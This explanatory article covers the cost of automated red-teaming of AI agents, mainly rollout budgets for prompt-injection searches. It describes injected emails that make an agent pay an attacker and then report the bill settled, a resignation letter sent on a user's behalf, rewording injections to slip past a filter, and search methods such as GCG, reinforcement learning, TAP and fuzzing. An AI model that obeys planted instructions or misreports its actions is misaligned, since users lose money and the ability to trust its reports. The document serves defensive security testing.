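# Rollout cost and query budgets in automated red-teaming of long-horizon AI agents

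## What happens in one attack attempt against an agent

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes an attack, tries it, looks at the outcome and tries again. Against a chatbot, each try takes one prompt and one reply. But many AI systems are now agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until they finish a task. An agent might search an inbox, open a message, make a payment and report back. Testing one attack on an agent can mean running the whole task, so the number of runs a tester can do limits what an automated search can find.

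Much of this testing concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from the user's task. This works because the language model receives the user's request and the outside content as text in the same input, and has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

### Paying a bill, step by step

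In this section's example, an email assistant can read the user's inbox and make payments. The example adapts a task from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. In the original task, a banking assistant pays a bill stored in a file; here the bill comes by email. The target is the whole assistant, including its model, its tools, the surrounding software and any defences. The attacker is the model or program that writes the attacks and learns from how the target responds. Its goal here is to have the money sent to an account it chooses.

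1. The user asks the assistant to pay the December electricity bill. The user is honest and knows nothing about the attack.
2. The agent calls its search tool and gets back a list of messages.
3. It opens the one that looks like the bill. The attacker's text sits in the body of this message, which makes the message body the insertion point: the place in the agent's environment that holds the planted text. Up to now the run has gone exactly as it would have without an attack.
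4. The message joins the user's request and the earlier tool results in the model's input, and the model chooses its next action. It may use the payment details from the real bill or the ones the attacker planted.
5. The agent calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. Some targets have a defence at this step, such as a rule that blocks unknown accounts or a request for the user's confirmation.
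6. The agent perhaps checks that the payment went through, archives the message, and tells the user that it has paid the bill.

These six steps make up one rollout, a complete run of the agent from the user's request to its last action. The trajectory is the ordered record of every action and tool result in that run. An attempt is one test of one candidate attack against the target. Each attempt requires a rollout unless the tester finds a way to shorten the run.

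The agent's final answer can look normal even when the attack has worked, so it is poor evidence of what happened. In *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that automatically rewrites injections to suit the agent under test, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a run of the original bill task in which the agent paid the attacker and then reported the bill settled. The test therefore needs a judge, which is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In AgentDojo, the judge is a short piece of code that inspects the environment after the run. For the bill, it would check whether money had gone to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred code to a language model because a model would also have to read the planted text, and a good enough injection might hijack the judge along with the agent.

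Testers can learn little from one attempt, so they run many test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. ASR at k is the share in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits an attacker who can try again, for example by sending another email.

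An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still have a high ASR at k. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic described an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the company's extra injection safeguards, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The definition of a target also has to include more than the model. In this test, a safety classifier routed 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that model handled every request in which an attack succeeded.

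### How this differs from attacking a chatbot

The usual attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get the model to produce forbidden content. The attacker types a prompt, the model replies, and the judge reads the reply. Some jailbreaks run over several turns, but success still depends on the text the model produces. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that an attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent calls the right tools with the right arguments, often after several steps of reasoning. For example, an attack meant to send money to a particular account fails if the agent gets one digit of the account number wrong.

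The result of an attempt therefore comes late. In the bill example, the agent reads the planted text at step 3 and moves the money at step 5, which is quick for this field. AgentDojo's user tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and its attackers' goals take between one and twenty steps. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes attacks on a browser agent that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, with success signals that are "sparse and delayed". In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email during that task and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

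An attack can fail even after the agent's first response suggests it will succeed. Hofer and colleagues had a model score each candidate attack from 1 to 10 on that first response, which gave their search a finer signal than whether the attack eventually succeeded. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this judge missed none of the attacks that went on to succeed, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successes really were. The rest failed later, when the agent came to carry out the action. The early score can guide a search, but a tester who reported it as the result would have counted nearly twice as many successes as there were.

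The final verdict is also often just success or failure, and a failure can have very different causes. The agent may never have opened the message, may have read the planted text and ignored it, or may have followed it but mistyped the account number. A filter may also have removed the text first, as happened in Ma and colleagues' bill task. They protected the agent with PIGuard, a classifier that scores each sentence of a tool result so that the software can delete those that look like injected instructions. When the planted text was an explicit command, the filter removed nearly all of it and the agent had nothing to act on. When the attacker wrote the same goal as ordinary billing details, the text passed through unchanged and the agent paid. The first verdict alone would not have shown that the filter had stopped the attack before it reached the model.

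Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which involve much longer documents, because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of those cases. If an agent can't find the bill it was asked to pay, for example, it can't be made to pay the wrong person, and the attacker learns almost nothing from the rollout.

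The outcome of an attempt also depends partly on chance. Language models usually choose their words by sampling from probabilities, so an agent given the same request and the same planted text twice may behave differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it reports that the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% after one attempt at each attack to 80% after 25.

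A little arithmetic shows what lies behind the second number. If an attack succeeds on test case *i* with probability *pᵢ* each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

$$1-(1-p_i)^k$$

and ASR at k is the average of this over all the cases. Had every case had a 57% chance, 25 tries would have taken the figure to practically 100%. It stopped at 80%, so the cases must have differed a great deal, with some giving way easily and others resisting nearly every time. Repetition helps a lot where an attack works now and then. Where the chance is zero, it only uses up rollouts.

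For the same reason, a single failure does not show that the target is secure, and a single success may have been luck. Hofer and colleagues ran every finished injection six times. Their best method succeeded in only 4.7% of runs against GPT-5, yet over four separate searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Each search could produce a different injection, so the 30% combines the gain from rerunning an injection with the gain from trying a new one. Readers of an ASR at k should check whether k counts repeated runs of one injection or attempts with new ones.

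### What the attacker gets to see

The least an attacker can learn is whether the attack worked. Ma and colleagues designed their attacker for this case. For example, a thief who redirects payments can count those that arrive but never hears about those that don't. A single result cannot distinguish a lucky candidate from a reliable one, so they try each candidate on several user requests that lead the agent to the same planted text and rank candidates by the number of successes. This ranking is better than one based on single runs, but it requires several rollouts per candidate.

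With the full trajectory, the attacker can see where an attempt went wrong. For example, rewriting the planted text is pointless if the agent never opened the message, but the text needs only a small edit if the agent reached the payment tool and then used the wrong account number. OpenAI's automated attacker sends a candidate text to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the text before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show those reasoning traces to outside users, so a company testing its own agent can learn more from each run than an outsider could.

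Token probabilities give the attacker even finer feedback. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next one. Suppose one version of the planted email gives the attacker's account number a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the payment call, and a second version gives it one in a thousand. In both rollouts the agent will almost certainly pay the correct account, and the judge will record two failures. An attacker who can read the probabilities can see that the second version is far better and build on it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained at large scale, often giving it these probabilities and sometimes the full trajectory as well.

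There is decent evidence that feedback helps an attacker succeed more often with the same number of queries to the target. Wallace and colleagues tested an untrained attacker model that either made independent attempts or saw the result of each query before writing the next attack. With equal numbers of queries, it succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the advantage grew as the number of queries rose. The test used conversations in which the attacker tried to make the target break a higher-priority instruction. These conversations are much shorter than most agent tasks, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a task like the bill payment.

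More feedback does not always help the attacker. Ma and colleagues varied the feedback in tests on an agent running GPT-4o-mini behind the PIGuard filter. Telling the attacker which individual user requests had succeeded raised its attack success rate (ASR) on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%. But when they also explained why each injection had failed and revealed the filter's internal scores, ASR over all the tasks fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the attacker model focusing too much on getting past the filter, with texts that were worse at steering the agent. A planner who can supply detailed feedback should still check on a few cases that the attacker uses it well.

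### The planner's problem

Every rollout takes time and costs money, so a test starts with a rollout budget, which is the number of target rollouts the search may use. People also call it a query budget when each query starts a rollout. The planner wants the search to produce findings, which are distinct weaknesses that the tester has confirmed on the real target. Ten differently worded emails that exploit the same readiness to accept changed payment details count as one finding.

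A tester wants the most findings from a fixed number of rollouts, which must be divided among competing uses. With 600 rollouts, a tester could try 600 candidates once each, but would miss many that work one time in five. Running each candidate six times, as Hofer and colleagues did with their finished injections, shows much more reliably which ones work but covers only 100 candidates. Testing other insertion points and attacker goals uses the same 600 rollouts, whichever search method the tester picks.

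Published studies are often far larger than that. Hofer and colleagues' design of 80 task pairs, four searches and six runs takes 1,920 rollouts to score one attack method against one target, not counting any used in the searches themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. A team testing a single email assistant could probably afford far fewer attempts.

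## Estimating the cost of a rollout and of a finding

A planner with a fixed budget needs to estimate the cost of a rollout, which determines how many rollouts the budget will cover, and the cost of a finding, which gives an idea of how many weaknesses those rollouts will reveal. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so estimating the cost of a rollout mostly means counting tokens.

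### The price of one attempt

An attempt has four costs:

$$c = c_{\text{target}} + c_{\text{attacker}} + c_{\text{judge}} + c_{\text{environment}}$$

The target's cost covers everything the agent's model reads and writes during the rollout. The attacker is usually a language model too, and it reads the record of each attempt before writing the next. A code-based judge costs almost nothing to run, but a language model judge has to read the trajectory. The environment takes machine time because the simulated inbox or website must run throughout the rollout and be reset afterwards.

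On long tasks the target's input is usually the largest item. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the agent's software sends it the whole history again: the instructions, the user's request, and every earlier action and tool result. The provider charges for all of it each time. If the first call contains *s* tokens and each step adds *d* more, step *t* reads *s* + (*t* − 1)*d* tokens. Over *T* steps the model reads

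$$N = Ts + \frac{dT(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the length. Take a run of 50 steps that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step. The first term comes to 250,000 and the second to 2,450,000, so the model reads 2.7 million tokens, although the finished trajectory is only 105,000 tokens long. A run of 100 steps reads 10.4 million, nearly four times as many, and a run of 25 steps reads only 725,000.

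Providers soften this with prompt caching. They keep the processed form of a context and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. In the 50-step run, only 103,000 of the input tokens are new to the model, and the other 2,597,000 are repeats. If *A* is the number of new tokens and a repeated token costs a fraction *q* of the normal price, the bill equals that for

$$A + q\,(N - A)$$

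tokens at full price. With *q* at one tenth, this is about 363,000 tokens instead of 2.7 million.

The table below gives the cost of the example in dollars, using illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agent writes 400 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds. The attacker and the judge are language models with the same token prices, and each reads the finished trajectory once and writes 1,000 tokens. The environment runs for 15 minutes on a machine that costs $0.40 an hour.

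| Part of the attempt | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Target, input | $8.10 | $1.09 |
| Target, output | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Attacker | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Judge | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Environment | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $9.16 | $2.15 |

Real savings from caching are often smaller. The cache works only while the text matches from the beginning, so an agent that summarises its history loses the discount from the point of the change. Caches also expire, sometimes within minutes, so an agent can lose the discount while waiting for a slow website. Output can cost more than the table shows, because providers charge for a model's hidden reasoning as output. At 2,000 output tokens a step, the agent's output alone would cost $1.50.

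The attacker's share depends heavily on its design. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested four automated attackers on AgentDojo tasks against Qwen3.6-35B, a locally run open model, and counted the tokens that the attacker and target generated per attempt. The paper's own attacker writes one short line at a time, and its attempts used about 500 tokens each. PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), consults a library of past strategies, and its attempts used the most tokens, about 11,500 each. The budget for 32 PIMiner attempts on each test case was enough for up to 529 attempts with *AutoPI*'s attacker.

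That comparison reverses when the target is expensive. With caching, the 50-step rollout in the table costs $1.39 for the target alone, and ten thousand extra tokens of attacker output would add only $0.15. The 32 heavy attempts would then cost about $49 and the 529 light ones about $735. Reading PIMiner's long library would add to its cost, but probably not enough to close the gap. An attacker that reasons at length between attempts therefore saves money against a long-running agent on a commercial model, although it wastes money against a small local model.

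The environment may cost little money and still take up much of the schedule. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, reports timings for one successful attack on a web agent in a simulated forum. The whole test took about 15 minutes, including the preparatory runs used to find where to plant the attack text. The agent's browsing took just over five minutes; starting, filling and resetting the simulated sites took slightly longer. The judge took 14 seconds. At this pace, 600 tests run one after another would take 150 hours, so a planner with a deadline also has to budget for parallel copies of the environment.

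### What agents cost on ordinary tasks

We can check this arithmetic against measured bills. The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, records what it costs to run recent models through the OpenHands coding agent on five sets of tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping runs once their outcome is predictable, gives the index's June 2026 figures for three models. Running Claude 5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715, or $1.43 per task. Running it on the 54 tasks of Commit0 cost $674, or $12.48 per task. The table gives the cost per task for all the figures.

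| Task set | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 500 | $1.43 | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 500 | $1.47 | $0.92 | $1.62 |
| Commit0 (writing a code library from its specification) | 54 | $12.48 | $5.56 | $1.19 |
| GAIA (research questions for an assistant) | 165 | $7.91 | $0.74 | $1.80 |
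| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs reported with images) | 517 | $4.39 | $2.81 | $1.24 |

These figures come from ordinary tasks with no injected content, and they exclude the cost of running an attacker. An attack can also lengthen a run, if the agent carries out the attacker's goal as well as the user's, or shorten it, if the agent notices the injection and stops. The figures are therefore rough estimates of the target's share of the cost of an attempt.

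These rough prices range from $0.74 to $12.48, and the models' order by price changes with the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified and by far the cheapest on Commit0, where Claude 5 cost more than ten times as much. A planner therefore can't apply a price from one kind of task to another, even for the same model. The 600-rollout budget from the previous section would cost $858 at $1.43 per rollout and almost $7,500 at $12.48. Hofer and colleagues' design of 1,920 scoring rollouts would cost about $2,700 to $24,000 at the same two prices, although their AgentDojo tasks are shorter and so cheaper than the tasks priced here.

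A pilot of 20 or 30 rollouts on the agent itself gives a better cost estimate. It should record the length of the longest runs as well as the average, because input grows with the square of length. If half the runs take 25 steps and half take 75, the average input is 3.3 million tokens, compared with 2.7 million if every run takes 50 steps. A step limit keeps a few long runs from using up the budget, but it may cut off an attack that would have succeeded later.

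### From attempts to findings

The cost of a success includes all the failures before it. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average number needed for one success is 1/*p*, and the expected cost is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

At $2.15 per attempt, a success costs $43 on average at a 5% success rate and $215 at a 1% rate, but the actual cost varies widely. At a 1% success rate, a tester who pays for 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the tester needs 299 attempts, which cost about $643.

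The formula also assumes that every test case is equally hard, which can be misleading. In Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards, about one attempt in eleven succeeded, but the attacker made 258 attempts for each scenario it broke and spent 1,800 attempts on the nine scenarios it did not break. A tester who moved on after the first success in each scenario would have needed fewer attempts overall, but would still have made all 1,800 attempts on those nine.

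Moving from successes to findings takes four corrections. Some of the judge's verdicts are wrong, and someone has to check each reported success. Many of the confirmed successes repeat a known weakness. There may also be a fixed cost, such as training an attacker or building a test environment. Let *K* be that fixed cost, *n* the number of attempts, *p* the share of attempts that the judge marks as successes, *h* the cost of checking each one, *v* the share that survive the check, and *u* the share of those that are distinct. Then

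$$\text{cost per finding} = \frac{K + n\,(c + p\,h)}{n\,p\,v\,u}$$

Suppose a tester spends $500 on set-up and makes 600 attempts at $2.15 each. The judge marks 5% of them, or 30, as successes. Checking each success costs $20 for a few repeat runs and some of a person's time, so checking all 30 costs $600, more than the set-up. The checks confirm 24 successes, which reveal six distinct weaknesses. The total is $2,390, or about $398 per finding, roughly nine times the $43 given by *c*/*p*.

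Both *u* and *p* are hard to know in advance. The distinct share, *u*, tends to fall during a search that rewards success, because the search keeps returning to what has already worked, so doubling the attempts rarely doubles the findings. The judge can also miss real successes, which lowers *p* and raises the cost of every finding. The tester can detect this only by reading some of the trajectories marked as failures.

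Duplicates can considerably inflate the number of findings. Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks from their tests of web agents. Their results list 100 searches, and the successful ones add up to 44, so the total includes repeated successes against the same agent with the same goal. The planted text may have differed each time, but the 44 successes cover only 19 combinations of agent, user task and attacker's goal, or 11 if differences in agent and model are ignored. If only those 11 count as findings, the average cost per finding is four times the average cost per success.

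### Published costs for attacks on chat models

The most detailed published cost figures are for jailbreaks. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a program that generates attacks, keeping each change only if it improved the program's score. They ran two searches, one against four models with moderate safeguards and the other against two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

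| | Moderate targets | Better-defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Jailbreaks | 579 | 258 |
| Success rate | 43% | 5% |
| Total cost | $41.07 | $74.78 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.031 | $0.015 |
| Cost per jailbreak | $0.07 | $0.29 |
| Judging as a share of cost | 54% | 72% |

In the table, an attempt on the better-defended models cost half as much, because refusals are shorter than the answers a model writes when it complies. But the success rate was less than one-eighth as high, so the cost per jailbreak, *c*/*p*, was four times as high.

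Judging was the largest expense in both searches, since three language models read every prompt and response to make the verdicts more accurate. Under the first set of instructions, judges often counted a response as harmful merely for discussing a harmful topic, and only 66.5% of the successes they marked were real, averaged over three sets of human-labelled examples. Rewritten instructions raised that to 91.3%. Judging would probably be a smaller share of the cost when the target is an agent, because an agent's run costs far more than a single chat reply and a few lines of code can often do the judging.

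Gautam and colleagues' costs are approximate because they estimated token counts from text length and used GPT-4o's prices for two models without public ones. Their breakdown also omits the coding agent that ran the search. The $0.29 is the cost per successful jailbreak, not per distinct weakness. Two techniques produced 97% of the successes against the better-defended models, so if each technique counts as one finding, that search cost about $37 per finding. When the researchers sent the finished prompts again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. A tester who counted only jailbreaks that worked a second time would have paid two to three and a half times as much for each.

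The average also doesn't show when the successes came. For the first 100 of its 150 rounds, the second search seldom succeeded in more than 5% of its attempts. The first of the two productive techniques appeared in round 101, so a tester with two thirds of the budget would have missed both main weaknesses and finished with a much higher cost per jailbreak.

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AGENTICRED* that one search costs $500 to $1,000. In their method, a language model designs whole attack systems and carries the best one from each generation into the next. A search of ten generations occupied three GPUs for 120 hours each. Renting the GPUs accounts for nearly all of the estimate, and calls to the model that designed the systems cost about $10. The researchers shared the machines with other users, so they treat the estimate as an upper bound.

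This is the price of one search, so it isn't comparable to the $0.07 per jailbreak. The search produces an attack system that testers can reuse on other models, so its price is a fixed cost, *K* in the formula above. If a team used the system in ten tests, the search would add $50 to $100 to the cost of each test's own attempts. Both studies attacked chat models, which are much cheaper to test than agents. Gautam and colleagues paid $0.01 to $0.03 per attempt, while the ordinary agent tasks in the OpenHands Index cost $0.74 to $12.48 each.

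### What the agent studies report

Few studies of attacks on agents publish a dollar cost per success, and even fewer publish a cost per finding. Syros and colleagues break down time but not money. Damianakis and Psounis give the most complete account of rollouts and GPU time, but leave out the fees they paid for the commercial model they attacked, Claude Haiku 5.5. Those fees are likely to be the largest expense for anyone planning to red-team an agent that runs on a commercial model.

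Their rollout counts are still informative. They tested 97 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal against Haiku 5.5. AgentDojo's standard pre-written injection succeeded on four pairs at the first attempt, which took 97 rollouts, or about 24 per success. The adaptive attacker then made about 44,400 more rollouts and succeeded on two more pairs, or about 22,200 rollouts per success. Even at ten cents per rollout, each of those two would have cost more than $2,200. An average over the whole search, 44,500 rollouts for six successes, would obscure how few rollouts the first four took.

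The same attacker did much better against Qwen3.6-35B, breaking roughly 400 of 946 cases with 305,400 rollouts, or about 750 rollouts per success. Each success on Haiku 5.5 therefore took about ten times as many rollouts, before accounting for any difference in the price of a rollout. A planner can't rely on a success rate from a weaker target or a price from a different task.

Wang and colleagues let PIMiner make about ten attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo test cases. It broke 26 of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 on GPT-5.1 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which works out to at most about 12, 19 and 25 rollouts per broken case. These figures exclude the rollouts PIMiner used beforehand to build its strategy library, and the targets are models from 2025. Against the newer Haiku 5.5, Damianakis and Psounis needed about 6,100 rollouts with PIMiner to break five cases, or more than 1,200 per case.

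Training an attacker can cost far more than the test that follows. Damianakis and Psounis repeated one of the three training stages of Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and estimated that all three take about 90,000 target calls. If a commercial target cost ten cents per call, training would cost $9,000 before the first real attempt. A company that tests many agents may recover that cost, but a team with one email assistant almost certainly would not.

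### Falling prices and harder targets

These dollar figures will date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A tester whose attacker or judge model is good enough today should therefore be able to switch to an equally capable model for much less next year.

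Testers can't make that choice for the target, because they have to attack the model that the agent actually uses. Many companies move to a newer and more capable model instead of keeping last year's at a lower price. Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of ability, so it is a poor guide to the price of the latest models.

Longer tasks also offset part of the saving. If the 50-step run grew to 180 steps, with the same number of tokens added per step, its input would cost about ten times as much even with caching, which would cancel most of a 13-fold fall in price. Developers are giving agents longer tasks because the agents can now finish them, so this kind of cost growth is quite plausible, although managing the agent's history more tightly could slow it.

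A drop in the success rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the cost per success by ten, even if the price of a rollout stays the same. Success rates against Qwen3.6-35B and Haiku 5.5 differed by about that factor. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts on every case would have exceeded their budget. A planner whose agent uses one of those models has little published cost data and will have to estimate both the price of a rollout and the success rate from a pilot.

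## Choosing a search method for the rollouts available

After a pilot, the planner knows roughly how many rollouts the budget allows and can rule out some search methods regardless of their success rates. Published methods use from a handful to several hundred rollouts per test case, though the oldest evaluates the target model more than 200,000 times for a single case. The four families below are ordered from most rollouts needed to fewest.

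### Gradient search

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 to jailbreak chatbots. The attacker adds a string of adjustable tokens to the prompt and chooses a sentence for the model to produce, such as an agreement to help. GCG uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make that sentence more likely, tests a batch of these swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. The original settings were 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one attack string.

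Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to AgentDojo, with 15 adjustable tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. Each search ran for 800 steps of 256 candidates:

$$800 \times 256 = 204{,}800$$

Each of these evaluations is a single pass through the model that measures how probable the chosen sentence is, not a rollout in which the agent acts. A whole search therefore took about an hour and a half on one high-end GPU. The same number of rollouts would cost more than $20,000, even at ten cents each.

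GCG can't run directly on a commercial model because its gradient calculation needs the model's weights. Even where the weights are available, the gradient may not help much. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens, the ASR on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, against 25% with the gradient, on two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. GCG's usefulness therefore seems to come from testing a huge number of candidates, which a tester who pays for rollouts can't afford.

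### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model whose own weights change during the search. It writes a group of candidate injections, the tester runs each one against the target, and a training step makes the model more likely to write texts like those that beat the group's average. Most of these attackers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which weights candidate *i*, with reward *Rᵢ*, by

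$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If every candidate in the group fails, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the success probability of each candidate and *K* is the number of candidates. At a 1% success rate with 16 candidates, about 85% of groups would waste all 16 rollouts.

Much of the design work on these attackers addresses this problem. RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) adds a weaker model to the training environment that is easier to attack and so provides some early successes. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, which uses a second language model to compare each candidate with the best one so far. The estimated probability that the new candidate is better becomes part of its reward, so the attacker can learn from two failures if one looks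 more promising than the other. The comparison uses no target rollouts.

The rollouts still add up quickly. *PISmith* (2026), by Yin, Geng and colleagues, describes another attacker of this kind. Its AgentDojo schedule, as Ma and colleagues give it, covers seven attacker goals and 40 user tasks, with ten passes over the training data and 16 candidates each time:

$$7 \times 40 \times 10 \times 16 = 44{,}800 \text{ rollouts}$$

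This would cost $4,480 at ten cents per rollout, or about $62,000 at $1.39, the target's share of the cost of the cached 50-step run priced earlier.

Reported budgets for RL-Hammer differ. Ma and colleagues followed its released configuration, which makes 20 passes with 32 candidates each, or 640 rollouts per training prompt. Chen and colleagues, who followed what they describe as the original training procedure, give a budget of 3,900 queries for 114 training tasks, or about 34 per task. At 640 rollouts per task, 114 tasks would need 72,960. When planning to reproduce such a method, it is safer to calculate the number from the configuration than to rely on a quoted budget.

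AutoInject trains from scratch on each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with at most 260 evaluations per pair. It stops early if the attack works and the agent finishes the user's task. Running it on all 949 pairs in the current AgentDojo could take up to 246,740 rollouts, including up to 37,440 for the 144 banking pairs.

Whether training is worth this many queries depends on how resistant the target is. Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on the banking pairs with and without its two main parts, the weight updates and the comparison model. Against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, the full method reached an ASR of 98%, and the version with both parts removed reached 91%. Against the more resistant GPT-5-nano, the full method reached 37% and the reduced version 17%. An evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best candidates without training, reached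 14% on GPT-5-nano with the same number of queries.

So training helped most where successes were rare. However, AutoInject also learned from whether the user's own task succeeded, which an outside attacker would often not know. A company testing its own agent can check this, so the result applies better to in-house testing than to an outside attack.

### Tree search

A tree search does not change the attacker model's weights. It stores past candidate texts in a tree, where each new text branches off from the one it modifies, and selects which branches to extend.

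Hofer and colleagues used a version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), another method that began with chatbots. Their searches started from three branches. In each round the attacker model wrote three variations of every surviving candidate, and only the eight best went on to the next round. With five rounds, the most candidates a search could test was

$$9 + 4 \times 24 = 105$$

Many searches used fewer because they stopped once a candidate scored well enough. The scores came from the judge that reads only the agent's first response, so testing a candidate took much less compute than a full rollout, though some tests were repeated to make the score more reliable. The researchers ran full rollouts only at the end, to score the finished injections.

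GCG and TAP were each run in two ways. A single-task search writes an injection for one pair of user task and attacker goal. A universal search looks for wording that works when placed around any attacker goal, and tests each candidate on 18 training pairs. The table gives the results. Total hours are calculated for four searches on each of the 80 test pairs in the single-task case, and for four searches in total in the universal case.

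| Method | Hours per search | Searches | Total hours | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, universal | 2.4 | 4 | 10 | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| TAP, single-task | 0.6 | 320 | 192 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| GCG, universal | 21.9 | 4 | 88 | 24.1% | under 1% |
| GCG, single-task | 1.5 | 320 | 480 | 23.0% | under 1% |

TAP was clearly better than GCG and took less time, although the hours don't reflect the fees for GPT-5, which wrote TAP's attacks. GCG was also at a disadvantage in the GPT-5 column because GPT-5's weights aren't public, so its injections came from searches on small open models.

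Universal TAP reached the same ASR as single-task TAP in about a twentieth of the time, and on GPT-5 it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, compared with 14% for single-task TAP. A universal search can test at most 105 × 18 = 1,890 combinations of candidate and task, so four searches need at most 7,560, compared with up to 33,600 for 320 single-task searches. But the injections were not fully universal, since on GPT-5 they never succeeded in the travel tasks, which the researchers had kept out of the training set.

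A universal search also needs a strong attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, universal TAP's ASR on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, while single-task TAP's fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%. The choice of attacker also affects published rankings. Chen and colleagues rank AutoInject, at 42.5% on Qwen3-4B, above single-task TAP, at 36.6%, but that TAP score comes from the weaker attacker, and its 44.6% with GPT-5 would have put it slightly ahead.

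Some searches fail because the attacker model refuses or returns empty text. In an early version with GPT-5-mini, this happened in about 47% of search outcomes. Hofer and colleagues cut this to about 23% by changing the attacker's instructions and giving refusals the lowest score. A tester can check for this by reading a few dozen of the attacker's candidates before using any target rollouts.

TAP always extends the highest-scoring candidates, so its search can get stuck on variations of one idea. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by borrowing from fuzzing, a form of software testing that feeds a program many automatically altered inputs. The method starts with attack templates that have gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round it chooses a template, a small language model alters it, for example by shortening, expanding or rephrasing it, and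 the tester runs the new version on a sample of cases. A template's score is the share of cases it breaks, plus a bonus for cases that no earlier template had broken. The bonus steers the search away from known weaknesses, which helps a tester who wants distinct findings.

To choose the next template, AgentVigil uses an upper-confidence-bound rule. It picks the template with the highest value of

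$$s + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the template's score, *n* is the number of later versions descended from it, and *N* is the total of these counts over the whole tree. (The published rule also has a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The second term is large for templates that the search has hardly explored, and *C* sets how much this matters.

For example, let *C* be 0.2 and *N* be 30. A template with a score of 0.50 and 20 descendants gets 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58. Another with a score of 0.35 and two descendants gets 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.61, so the search tries the weaker template first. After two more descendants, the weaker template's value falls to 0.54, and the search switches to the stronger one.

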